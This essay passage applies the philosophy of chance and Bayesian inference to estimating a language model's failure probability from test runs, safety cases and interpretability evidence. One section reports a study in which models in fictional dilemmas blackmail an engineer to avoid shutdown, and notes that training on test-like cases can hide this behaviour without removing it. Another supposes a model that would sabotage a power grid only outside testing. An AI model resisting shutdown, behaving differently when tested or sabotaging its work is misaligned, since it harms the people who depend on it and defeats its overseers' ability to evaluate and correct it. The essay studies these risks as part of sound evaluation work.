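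Cariani has another objection that matters in practice. Under the principal principle, a credence of 0.05 conflicts with certainty that the chance is 0.01, but the principle doesn't determine which of the two should change. According to the accuracy argument, the evaluator should change the 0.05. But the 0.05 may be sensible and her certainty about the chance mistaken. An evaluator who cannot accept a credence of 0.01 should probably first ask whether she is really sure of the chance.

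Khawaja accepts that the justification has to mention chance, but denies that this makes it circular. On this view, people should form credences by methods that have a high chance of producing accurate ones, as long as the methods are practical to follow. Matching credences to what one takes the chances to be is such a method. It is reliable whether or not the person using it believes that it is, so the argument assumes nothing about that person's credences. But Khawaja treats it as a basic principle that a high chance of accuracy makes a method rational, and someone who doubts that chances should guide belief may doubt that too.

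Barrett and Chen try to remove the circularity by changing what a law about chances rules out. An ordinary law for independent runs with a 0.01 chance of failure allows an endless series in which half the runs fail. Such series have a total chance of zero, but inferring a credence of zero from that would already use the principle. Barrett and Chen's version of the law forbids any endless series whose long-run frequency of failure isn't 0.01. They also assume that a person's credences are "exchangeable", meaning that she gives the same credence to every ordering of the same outcomes. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that her credence in failure on the next run is then a weighted average of the possible long-run frequencies. The only possible frequency is 0.01, so her credence must be 0.01. For a finite series the match is approximate, and it improves as the series gets longer.

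Exchangeability is a substantial assumption, though Barrett and Chen argue that scientists make it whenever they treat electrons observed on Monday like those observed on Friday. It is reasonable for repeated runs of one prompt with fresh seeds, but not if the developer updates the model halfway through.

Bradley (2025), in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, starts from choices instead of beliefs. If two actions can lead to the same good result or the same bad one, we should choose the action that gives the good result a higher chance. Suppose the evaluator can win a prize by betting either that the next run will fail or that she will draw the only red ball from an urn of 50 balls. The chances are 0.01 and 0.02, so she should bet on the urn. But if her credence in failure is 0.05 and her credence in drawing red is 0.02, she will expect to do better by betting on the run. To avoid such choices,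 she must rank events by credence in the same order as by chance. Bradley shows that, with a rich enough range of events, this is possible only if her credences equal the chances.

A sceptic could reject Bradley's premise too, but she would then have to defend knowingly choosing the smaller chance of the same prize, which is much harder than defending an odd-looking credence.

### Caution and the cost of failure

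A more practical objection to the principle is that if a failure could seriously hurt someone, a careful evaluator might need to set their credence slightly above the known chance, just to be safe.

She should be careful, but not by changing her credence. Suppose that a developer is deciding whether to let a model carry out a task without supervision. Each successful run is worth 10 units, each failure costs 500, and not releasing the model is worth 0. With a known failure chance of 0.01, the expected value of a run is

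0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9

so the developer should release it. The evaluator then points out that the figure of 500 leaves out the harm to people outside the company, and that the full cost of a failure is 2,000. The expected value becomes

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10.1

and the developer should not release it. The evaluator's credence in failure was 0.01 throughout. Another way to put this is that release is worthwhile only if the credence in failure is below 10/(10 + cost), and the higher cost lowers this threshold from about 0.02 to about 0.005.

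Raising her credence to 0.05 would also have prevented the release, since the expected value at the original cost would be −15.5. But she would then use the false belief in other decisions. Suppose the developer must use either this model or an older system with a known failure chance of 0.03. If she has raised only the new model's figure, she will recommend the older system and get three times as many failures. Raising the cost of a failure doesn't have this effect, because the cost applies to both systems. She would also tell the staff who handle failures to expect 500 in 10,000 runs instead of 100. And her managers might add a safety margin without knowing that her figure already includes one.

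She might try to defend the higher credence by changing the measure of accuracy so that errors count more when the run fails. If they count five times as much, the credence with the lowest expected error is about 0.048. But this number combines how strongly she believes that the run will fail with a judgement about how bad it is to miss a failure. If she then multiplied it by how bad a failure would be, she would count that judgement twice.

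An evaluator can also be cautious without relying on expected value. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, argue that rationality requires people to follow the principal principle but not to value a risk in proportion to its chance. So an evaluator could treat a 0.01 chance of disaster as more than a hundredth as bad as the disaster itself. They also reject the idea that chances should stop mattering to us once we know the outcome. The evaluator could therefore object to having exposed users to a 1% risk even if nobody was harmed. Either attitude might justify a very strict limit on release, and she could hold both while keeping her credence in failure at 0.01.

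## What should an evaluator believe when the failure chance is unknown?

An evaluator rarely knows a model's chance of failure. What she usually has is a set of test results and a range of chances that might have produced them. Lewis's questionnaire ends with a fourth question about this situation. You have no inadmissible evidence about a coin, but you are unsure whether it is fair. Your credence is 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. How strongly should you believe that the coin will land heads? Lewis answers 62%:

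(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62

### The expected chance

If you were sure that the chance of heads was 35%, the principal principle would require a credence of 35%. So your credence in heads, given that hypothesis, should be 35% even while you doubt the hypothesis. The ordinary laws of probability do the rest. Your credence in heads is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of your credence in each one times your credence in heads given that it is true. In Lewis's symbols,

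C(A | E) = the sum, over every possible x, of C(X | E) × x

This sum is the expected chance, the average of the possible chances weighted by credence in each. It need not equal any of those chances. In Lewis's example you are certain that the chance of heads is not 62%, but 62% is still the right credence.

Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that a model's chance of failing on some prompt is 0.001, and 10% sure that it is 0.02. Her expected chance is 0.0009 + 0.002 = 0.0029. More than two-thirds of this comes from the hypothesis she thinks unlikely, so if she used the most likely value, she would understate the risk by a factor of almost three.

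She then runs the model 100 times and sees no failures. The probability of this is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 if the chance is 0.001, and 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 if it is 0.02. She multiplies her credence in each chance by the matching probability, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Her credence in the higher chance falls from 10% to 1.6%, and her expected chance falls to 0.0013. The clean runs help her because she doesn't already know the chance. They are admissible evidence, so they would not change the credence in failure of someone who did.

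### Ten thousand clean runs

Suppose the evaluator has seen 10,000 runs without a failure and began with a uniform prior, meaning that before the tests she spread her credence evenly over every chance of failure from 0 to 1. After n runs without a failure, this prior gives an expected chance of failure of 1/(n + 2), so her credence that the next run will fail should be 1/10,002.

She may care more about whether the model will fail at all in its next 10,000 runs. If the chance of failure is x, the probability of m clean runs is (1 − x)ᵐ. Averaging this over her updated credences about x gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which here is 10,001/20,001. Her credence in at least one failure should therefore be about 50%.

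*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same result for programs that run continuously. Someone who starts with no opinion and watches a program work for some period should give even odds that it will work for another period of the same length. Requirements for civil aircraft often allow fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To justify even odds of a billion hours without failure by testing alone, engineers would have to watch the system work for a billion hours, about 114,000 years.

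There is a tempting shortcut that gives a different answer. If the evaluator treats 1/10,002 as the known chance, her credence in at least one failure in the next 10,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,002)¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Both methods predict the same average number of failures, almost exactly one. They differ because she can't treat the runs as independent when she doesn't know the chance they share. A failure on the next run would be evidence of a higher chance, and would nearly double her credence in a failure on the run after that, from 1/10,002 to 2/10,003. If she knew the chance, a failure would not change her credence. An unknown chance should therefore make her more confident both that there will be no failures and that there will be many. She should give 50% to no failures, against 37% with the known chance, and about 3% to five or more, against 0.4%.

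*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses the standard names for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is "in the world", such as how a fair coin will land, and epistemic uncertainty is "about the world", such as whether the coin is fair. More tosses reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. The shortcut wrongly treats all of the evaluator's uncertainty as aleatory.

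She still needs only the expected chance to predict the next run, or the average number of failures over any period. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts failures in deployment this way, multiplying an estimated failure probability by the number of queries. But to find the probability of at least one failure in that period, she has to consider the whole range of possible chances.

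She should also avoid confusing the expected chance with an upper bound. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which counts wrong answers to mathematics problems as failures, gives a model with no failures in a million runs an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million. A model with exactly that chance of failure would complete a million runs without failing about once in 200 attempts, so the test does not quite rule it out. Under a uniform prior, the expected chance is only about one per million.

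### How much the prior decides

A uniform prior is a strong and rather odd opinion, even though it sounds neutral. Before any tests, someone who holds it is 99.9% sure that the model's chance of failure per run is above 1 in 1,000, and 50% sure that it is above one half.

Suppose that the evaluator instead puts half her prior on a chance of exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly. A model that cannot fail is certain to pass 10,000 tests. If the chance is somewhere in the evenly spread half, the average probability of passing them is only 1/10,001. After the tests, her credence that the model can fail at all is therefore 1/10,002. If it can, her expected chance is 1/10,002 as before, so her credence in failure on the next run is

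1/10,002 × 1/10,002 ≈ 1 in 100 million

The tests are the same, but the answer is 10,000 times lower.

Littlewood and Rushby call software "possibly perfect" if it might be free of any fault that could cause a critical failure, however long it runs. They had in mind Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system uses about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to call it perfect, and its chance of failing when needed had to be no higher than 0.001. The backup is simple and hard-wired, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults. If the probability that they are wrong is 0.01, the chance that both systems fail when needed is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. This holds even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.

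A language model is unlikely to have a failure chance of exactly zero. The usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. If at least one possible response counts as a failure, the query-level chance is also above zero, unless the software discards unlikely tokens. It could still be so small that no amount of use would reveal it, which would make it zero for practical purposes.

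A credence of one half that the chance is this small is harder to justify. Littlewood and Rushby mention a formal specification, a proof that the program satisfies it, and tests without failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that engineers normally base such confidence on a strong understanding of how a system works. They think nobody has this understanding of systems built by machine learning, so evaluators must rely on tests from the outside, "which deliver very low confidence". They recommend adding a simple, thoroughly checked guard to monitor the model, much like the arrangement at Sizewell.

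A developer's record does not help much either. Littlewood and Strigini start from a uniform prior and show that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its projects, the credence that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company's first eight models were all safe, an evaluator's credence that the ninth will be safe would be only 90%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An evaluator who cannot justify a complete prior may be able to justify part of one. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from the credences the evaluator can defend, then searches all the priors that agree with them for the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this method.

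Suppose the evaluator can defend a credence of one half that the chance of failure is zero, but has no view about how to distribute the other half. In the worst case, all of it goes on a single chance, high enough to make future failures a real danger but low enough that 10,000 tests could easily have produced none. For a failure on the next run, this worst-case chance is about 0.00013, and her credence in that failure is 1 in 36,000. For at least one failure in the next 10,000 runs, the worst-case chance is about 0.00009, and her credence is 17%.

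| Credences before 10,000 clean runs | Next run fails | At least one failure in the next 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 in 10,002 | 50% |
| Half on zero, half spread evenly | 1 in 100 million | 0.005% |
| Half on zero, half in the worst place | 1 in 36,000 | 17% |

The last two rows both put half the credence on perfection. The middle row is reassuring almost entirely because it spreads the other half evenly, which puts very little credence on small chances of failure. Few people who spread their credence this way would notice that they had made that assumption.

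Salako and Muhammad show that an evaluator who starts from a uniform prior also needs more clean runs when being cautious in this way. With that prior, 4,602 clean runs are enough for 99% credence that the next 46 will be clean too. If the evaluator keeps only the prior's credences for three ranges of failure chance, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, and assumes the worst within each range, the same conclusion requires 46,861 clean runs, about ten times as many.

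If the evaluator has said only that she is 90% sure the model is perfect, a single failure refutes that hypothesis, and the remaining 10% of her credence could all be on a chance of failure close to 1. Her worst-case credence that the model will work next time is then zero, even if it has also succeeded a million times. Salako and Muhammad argue that this is not too conservative, because it reflects how little the evaluator claimed to know. To avoid this result, she would need evidence that the model is very reliable even if it is not perfect.

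The worst-case method is better used to check whether a decision depends on opinions the evaluator cannot defend. She should not adopt the worst case as her own belief. Salako and Muhammad note that the worst-case priors do not represent the assessor's own beliefs, and that different questions have different worst cases, as the figures of 0.00013 and 0.00009 illustrate. No single set of credences gives both answers in the last row of the table.

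*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a similar choice with a committee. Each member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine members put the chance that an action will cause harm at 0.001 and the tenth puts it at 0.2. The expected chance is about 0.021, but only the tenth member's figure is sure to be at least as high as the true one. Bengio and colleagues want to use cautious figures like the tenth member's, adjusted for how plausible each theory is, to block an AI system's dangerous actions. This is a rule for deciding how to act, and a person who had to bet on whether harm would occur should still use 0.021.

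### Do the tests resemble use?

All these calculations treat the test runs and the later runs as exchangeable, so the order of the outcomes makes no difference to the evaluator's credences. If she has reason to expect failures in one group rather than the other, the formulas do not apply.

This assumption can fail when tests are correlated. Suppose she is 90% sure that runs are independent, each with a 0.0001 chance of failure. She gives the other 10% to the possibility that the surrounding software has a fault that appears in one session out of 100 and makes every run in that session fail. She then completes 10,000 runs in a single session without a failure. This result has a probability of 37% if the runs are independent and 99% if the fault exists, so her credence in the fault rises from 10% to 23%. Her credence that the first run of a new session will fail more than doubles, from 0.0011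 to 0.0024.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a more general version of this problem. If tests may be correlated and the earlier evidence is weak, a conservative assessor can eventually lose confidence in a program as clean runs accumulate. In the example, the evaluator could avoid this by spreading the same number of runs across many sessions. Ten clean runs in each of 1,000 sessions would have all but ruled out the fault.

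The inputs in deployment can also differ from those in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives two reasons why tests miss failures that later appear in deployment. Users may send queries that are more likely to cause failures, and even if they don't, they often send orders of magnitude more queries than the testers did. The clean-run formulas can account for the larger number of queries, but not for a change in the kind of queries users send.

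Suppose the evaluator is 95% sure that her test inputs represent real use. If they do not, she expects a failure chance of 0.01, and she thinks the model would pass the tests anyway. Her expected chance of failure cannot fall below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, however many clean runs she collects. After 10,000 clean runs it is about 0.0006, so a million would barely lower it. She would do better to find out what users send.

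Training can also make a model behave differently on tests than it does elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which Anthropic's models face fictional dilemmas and can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They used models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the test, so the models could not have learned about it during that training. They then generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation.

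The model's rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much such data reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

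Training on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice worked better. It matched the best result on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit, even though the conversations looked much less like the test.

So two models can both score 1% on this test and still warrant different credences about what they will do elsewhere. An evaluator who sees only the scores has no reason to distinguish them. Once she learns how the developer achieved each score, she should expect more failures in new situations from the model trained on near-copies of the test. The training history is admissible evidence about the deployment-level rate, which the test score alone does not settle. Kutasov and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own success, describing Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the dilemmas as a result on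 their current tests and not as a guarantee.

### Confidence in a safety case

Developers increasingly combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Bloomfield and Rushby say it should contain two judgements, one about how safe the system is and one about how confident people can be in that assessment. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare the second judgement to a weather forecaster's record. If a forecaster is wrong one time in 20, people should have 95% confidence in a forecast of sun or any other weather.

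Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case for the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. An evaluator can calculate confidence in the whole by multiplying the confidence in each component, which assumes that they are independent, or by adding up the doubts about each and subtracting the total from 100%. Either way, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in every component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95 and 7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%. With 95% confidence in each component, multiplying would give only about 70% for the whole.

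They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% on questions about uncertain future events, and a full safety case would have many more components. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they tried having language models act as a panel of experts. The resulting numbers may be consistent but still inaccurate, especially if the models share blind spots. A more promising suggestion is to support one claim with several different arguments, so that it still has support if one fails.

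Even a well-supported confidence level does not give the evaluator a credence in failure. Suppose she is 95% confident that the chance of failure is at most 0.0001. If she has no view about what happens when this claim is false, her expected chance could be as high as

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

which is 500 times the figure in the claim. She probably does not think that the model would fail every time if the claim were false, but the safety case should say what she does think. Otherwise, the 5% doubt may matter far more than the 0.0001.

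### Failures that have never happened

These problems are worst for failures without precedent, the most extreme being human extinction caused by AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of this risk are guesses, because they have neither a comparable set of past events nor a reliable theory behind them. In contrast, insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones.

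In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

A good record on other questions cannot show whom to trust either. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. Under squared error, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the first one score better. This is because the penalty from the accuracy argument, (c − p)², is tiny when c and p are both small. A credence of 0.01 in a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high, but it adds only about 0.0001 to the expected error.

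These are good reasons not to base public policy on a bare number, but they apply much less to ordinary model testing. If an evaluator has defined failure and can run the same prompt thousands of times, she has plenty of comparable events. Cases between these two are harder. Suppose she suspects that a model would sabotage its work only if it controlled a power grid, which it never does in tests. The model would pass every test whether or not her suspicion was true, so if her credence was 5% before 10,000 clean runs, it should still be 5% afterwards.

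Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, respect but reject some engineers' conclusion that nobody should put probabilities on such design faults. They argue that people who disagree about which safety practices to require are disagreeing about which ones make accidents rare enough, and need probabilities to argue about that. If people find through this argument that they have little reason for confidence before deployment, Littlewood and Strigini count that as a benefit of using probabilities.

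The evaluator's 5% seems meaningful as a credence, and she has to act on some credence whether or not she writes it down. But the tests give a colleague who started at 0.1% no reason to adopt her figure, because they support neither number. When she reports the 5%, she should explain where it came from and what evidence would change it. More runs of the same kind would not change it, but evidence from inside the model might, because a model that would fail only with control of a power grid could differ internally from one that would never fail, even if both gave the same answers in every test.

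## Is evidence about a model's internal computations admissible?

Suppose the evaluator knows that a model's chance of failing on some prompt is 0.001. Interpretability researchers then tell her they have found something alarming inside the model. Should she now be more than 0.1% confident that the next run on that prompt will fail?

In Lewis's sense, evidence is admissible if it makes no difference to someone who already knows the chance, whereas in a courtroom admissible evidence may influence the verdict. Handfield and Wilson call evidence that is admissible in Lewis's sense "epistemically redundant". By definition, then, it can never override a known chance. The evaluator needs to find out which internal evidence is admissible, and relative to which chance. The relevant chance for her is the query-level chance, which concerns one fixed input. An internal reading can move her credence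 further from a deployment-level rate, because it may reveal what kind of input the model has received.

### What Lewis counted as admissible

The first of Lewis's two kinds of generally admissible information is history. As a rule, a statement entirely about what has happened up to some time is admissible relative to the chances at that time. Before a coin toss, this covers every earlier toss of that coin and others like it, as well as every detail of the coin's structure, however obscure. An X-ray that revealed a lump of lead inside the coin would be as admissible as a list of past results.

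A model's weights are like the coin's structure. Training fixes them before the run begins, so any fact about them is a fact about the past, even if researchers took a year to find it. If the evaluator really knows the model's chance of failing, learning such a fact should not change her credence in failure. This holds even though interpretability evidence can explain why a model fails, whereas test results only show how often. The X-ray likewise explains why the coin lands as it does, but it doesn't help someone who already knows the chance of heads predict the next toss.

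Lewis wrote "as a rule" because he could imagine exceptions, such as a past that contained time travellers who had already seen the toss. Others think there are more exceptions. *On the Inadmissibility of Some Historical Information* argues that some ordinary facts about the past are inadmissible if chances depend on the overall pattern of events. Wallmann and Hawthorne's *Admissibility troubles for Bayesian direct inference principles* finds that several kinds of statement that seem admissible are not.

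A statement can also sound as if it is only about the past when it is partly about the future. Lewis's example is "Fred was mortally wounded at 11:58", which is true only if Fred later dies of the wound. An interpretability researcher could inadvertently make such a statement by labelling a pattern of activations "the start of a harmful response". The activations have already occurred, but the label is correct only if a harmful response follows.

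The other kind of admissible information concerns how chance depends on history. Lewis's example is the generalisation that any coin with a certain structure would be fair. Interpretability researchers would like similar generalisations, such as "any model with this component has a 0.1 chance of failing on this prompt". Such a statement does not reveal how any particular run will turn out. Lewis also held that any combination of admissible statements is admissible, so a generalisation about models remains admissible when combined with a full description of the weights.

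The principal principle, however, applies only if the evidence is compatible with the stated chance. If the researchers find the component and the generalisation is correct, the model's chance of failing on the prompt is 0.1, not 0.001. The evaluator therefore can't accept the stated chance of 0.001, the finding and the generalisation, and then call the finding redundant. She has to give up one of the three.

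Lewis illustrates admissibility by picturing all the possible worlds spread out on a sheet divided into tiny squares. The worlds in one square share the same history up to now and the same rules about how chance depends on history. A world is black if the run fails in it and white if it does not. From a distance each square looks grey, and a darker shade means a higher chance of failure. Someone who knows the chance knows the shade of her square but not which square of that shade she is in. Admissible evidence rules out whole squares, so the remaining ones are still the same shade. Inadmissible evidence cuts through squares and may leave a larger share of the black part than of the white.

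### Disputes about the definition

Meacham uses this picture to define admissibility. Evidence is admissible relative to a statement about a chance if the two together cover only whole squares. This fits what Lewis said about history, and Meacham finds it puzzling that Lewis claimed to have no definition. Lewis may have said this partly because the squares depend on a clear division between past and future, which some possible worlds lack, including those where time loops.

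Lewis originally made admissibility depend only on the time. Thau objected in 1994 that evidence can be admissible relative to one outcome and inadmissible relative to another, and Lewis agreed. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited*, give a short proof that time alone is not enough. Suppose E, the proposition that a model's next response will begin with "Sure", has a chance of 0.01. If E were admissible relative to every outcome, it would be admissible relative to itself. The principle would then require a credence of 0.01 in E, given that chance and E, but the credence in any proposition, given that it is true, is 1.

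Lewis also came to think that admissibility has degrees, because a statement might reveal so little about the future that it hardly affects anyone's credence. These degrees are hard to measure sensibly. Masterton (2013) points out in *Understanding Admissibility* that if we measure them by how far the evidence moves a probability, an infallible seer's forecast that a coin will land heads is more admissible than the same seer's forecast that a die will land on five, even though both forecasts settle the outcome.

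Masterton prefers to define admissibility by screening off. E is admissible for A if, whatever the chance of A, learning E would not change the credence in A of someone who already knows that chance. The definition must specify whose credence counts. If it is one person's, then the day of the week is inadmissible for someone convinced that any coin she tosses on a Tuesday will land heads. Requiring the condition to hold for every reasonable person avoids this result, but then we can't use the definition to settle a disputed case, because we would first have to know whether it was reasonable to let the evidence matter. Masterton accepts this limitation on the grounds that a definition can clarify what a word means without helping anyone apply it.

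It may be simpler to rewrite the principle so that it doesn't need the word. Schwarz, in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, compares chance to an expert. If you know something that the expert may not know, you should not adopt her opinion as it stands. You should ask what she would think if she knew it too. Let f be the function that gives the chance of every outcome. For someone who knows f but has no other relevant evidence, the credence in both A and E should be f(A and E), and the credence in E should be f(E). Dividing one by the other gives the credence she should have in A once she learns E:

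C(A | f and E) = f(A and E) / f(E) = f(A | E)

The result is the chance of A given E, or f(A | E). This formula applies to any evidence that has a chance of its own. The original principle is the special case in which f(A | E) equals f(A), and we can call E admissible for A when they are equal. Hall had earlier proposed a similar definition, which requires a person to be certain that A and E are independent according to the chance function.

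Meacham also thinks the restriction to admissible evidence is needed only for one way of writing the principle. We can drop the restriction if we say instead that credence should match the chance given a complete history and a complete theory of chance.

Wroński and colleagues would drop all mention of admissibility, partly because sometimes no evidence can leave a chance unchanged. With a fair six-sided die, the chance of rolling a 4 or a 5 is 1/3. Learning that the result is odd does not change this, since one of the three odd numbers is a 5. If the die instead has five equally likely sides, the chance is 2/5. Evidence leaves this unchanged only if two-fifths of the results it allows are 4s or 5s, which is impossible unless it allows all five results and so rules nothing out. The same problem arises whenever the number of equally likely possibilities is prime. Wroński and colleagues also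 show that in large sets of equally likely possibilities, two events picked at random are almost never exactly independent.

This is a good argument against expecting perfect independence, but it seems weaker against the ordinary idea of irrelevant evidence. If we treat rain as a fair coin toss unconnected with the five-sided die, there are ten equally likely combinations of weather and roll, and the weather is exactly independent of the roll. People also don't pick evidence at random from all the events that could be described. For an evaluator, evidence that moves her credence from 0.001 to 0.0010001 is close enough to admissible.

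Schwarz's formula is especially convenient for language models because a model's scores give a probability to every possible response. For any fact about the response, we could in principle calculate the chance of failure given that fact. With a coin, we may have no idea what chance to assign to some piece of evidence.

### Weights, prompts, words and seeds

These philosophers' tests are easy to apply to a simplified language model. Suppose every response to a certain prompt begins with either "Sure" or "Sorry". The chance of "Sure" is 0.01, and a tenth of the responses that begin this way are failures. Responses that begin with "Sorry" never fail. The query-level chance of failure is therefore 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. As in the earlier example, the random number generator accepts 10,000 seeds. A hundred of them produce "Sure", and ten of these, including seed 4,217, produce a failure.

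An evaluator who knows all the chances, but not yet which seed the software will use, might learn any of the following:

| What she learns | Her credence that this run fails |
|---|---|
| Any fact about the weights | 0.001 |
| The activations on the prompt | 0.001 |
| The activations just after "Sure" | 0.1 |
| The activations just after "Sorry" | 0 |
| That the seed is 4,217, and which seeds fail | 1 |

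The chance of 0.001 is the chance for a model with exactly these weights, so it already takes facts about them into account. The main practical danger is that the figure was measured on different weights. If the developer has trained the model further since measuring its chance of failure, the evaluator knows the old model's chance, which may well not account for a discovery about the new weights.

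**Activations on the prompt.** Before the software samples any output, the activations follow from the weights and the prompt, apart from hardware effects. If G is a full description of the weights and the prompt, and E is the reading, then G already implies E. "G and E" is therefore just a longer way of stating G, and

C(A | G and E) = C(A | G)

Suppose a model runs the same prompt 1,000 times and fails once. The activations on the prompt are the same in every run, so a detector that reads only these activations must give the failed run the same score as the 999 successes. Even a score of 99% for harmful intent can't help anyone pick out the run that fails.

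The reading can be admissible even though the evaluator probably could not have worked it out herself and may find it surprising. If she is already certain of the query-level chance, she learns nothing more from the reading about whether the model will fail on that prompt.

**Activations after some output.** Once the software has sampled a word, the activations depend on that word as well as on the weights and the prompt. A reading can therefore reveal how a chance process has turned out so far. In Lewis's labyrinth, the news that the walker's chance of reaching the centre will have fallen to 26% by 11:30 is inadmissible at 11:00 because it is "a giveaway about your bad luck in the first half hour". In the same way, a reading that could occur only after "Sure" gives away the first word, and raises the chance of failure from 0.001 to

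0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

This follows a general rule that Lewis derives from the principal principle. A later chance equals the earlier chance conditional on everything that has happened in between. So the possible later chances must average out to the earlier one, as they do here: 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.001. If a reading raises the evaluator's credence in some runs, it must therefore lower it in others. Here it raises her credence from 0.001 to 0.1 in one run out of 100, and lowers it to 0 in the other 99.

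At 11:00 the map is admissible, but news of where the walker will be is not. Lewis allows the walker to know that if she were to reach a certain point by 11:30, her chance would then be 26%. Likewise, the evaluator may know before the run that a response beginning with "Sure" has a 0.1 chance of failing, and this gives her no reason to depart from 0.001. Some conditionals do reveal inadmissible news, though. If someone tells her, "If the prompt is in English, this run's chance of failing will rise to 0.1 after the first word," she can infer that the first word will be "Sure", because she can see that the prompt is in English.

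After the software has sampled "Sure", the relevant chance of failure is 0.1. The word and the activations that follow from it are both history relative to this new chance, and so admissible. Someone who has read the word and knows the new chance would therefore learn nothing more from the activations about whether this run will fail. In practice, an evaluator watching a half-finished response rarely knows its current chance of failure, and the activations may help her estimate it.

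Schwarz doubts that anyone ever has evidence that is inadmissible relative to the *present* chance, because any evidence we have is already part of the world's history. On this view, the evaluator moves away from 0.001 after the reading only because that figure is out of date. I find this the most helpful way to think about monitoring a run, because each new word can change the chance and the readings help the monitor track those changes.

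Whether the seed is admissible depends on the dispute about determinism. On Lewis's view, it is admissible, but anyone who accepts 0.001 as a chance has to treat the seed as inadmissible relative to that chance.

List and Pivato (2015) argue in *Emergent Chance*, as Glynn does, that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and chancy at a higher one. If we describe a language model only by its weights and the text so far, it is indeterministic, because the same text can continue in several ways. Adding the state of the random number generator to the description leaves only one possible continuation. List and Pivato count all information about the past as admissible, but the probabilities at each level cover only events that we can describe at that level, and we can't describe the generator's state at the level of weights and text.

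The activations belong to this higher level, because the weights and the text so far determine them. The generator is a separate piece of software, so an evaluator who completely understood the neural network still would not know which seed the generator was about to use. The sampled text does provide evidence about the seed. In the example, the word "Sure" narrows the possible seeds from 10,000 to 100. A response of a few hundred words can involve so many random choices that only one seed could have produced it. Someone with enough computing power could then find that seed and predict the rest of the response, so the ordinary chances apply only for people who have not done this.

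An evaluator can learn the same thing from an old log with much less work. Suppose a colleague ran today's prompt yesterday with the same seed, and the log shows a failure. Hardware effects aside, this ordinary record of the past also shows how today's run will end, which makes it the closest thing an evaluator has to the crystal balls that philosophers imagine.

Meacham argues that even a crystal ball's prediction would be admissible evidence. If the ball is infallible and has predicted heads, then the history of the world already guarantees heads, so the chance of heads after the prediction is 1, not 50%. Schwarz makes a similar argument about an oracle whose accuracy the laws of nature guarantee, and adds that if the oracle has merely been lucky so far, its next prediction should not affect anyone's credence. On their view, given the log, today's chance of failure is 1. Someone who keeps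 the query-level chance of 0.001 would say that the log is inadmissible. Either way, the evaluator should be almost certain that the run will fail.

### Doubts about the stated chance

An evaluator who hears of something alarming in a model's weights will usually start to doubt the developer's figure for the chance of failure. Her doubt is reasonable, and the evidence is still admissible, because it changes her credence in failure only by changing her opinion about the chance.

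Suppose she is 95% sure that the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000, as the developer claims, and 5% sure that it is 1 in 10. Her expected chance is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

or 0.5%. Researchers then find a certain component in the weights. She thinks that half of all models with the higher chance would have this component, but only one in 20 of those with the lower chance, so the finding favours the higher chance by 10 to 1. Her credence in the higher chance becomes

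(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.345

and her expected chance becomes

0.655 × 0.0001 + 0.345 × 0.1 ≈ 0.035

or 3.5%. The finding has made her about seven times as confident that the next run will fail, even though she still thinks the developer is probably right.

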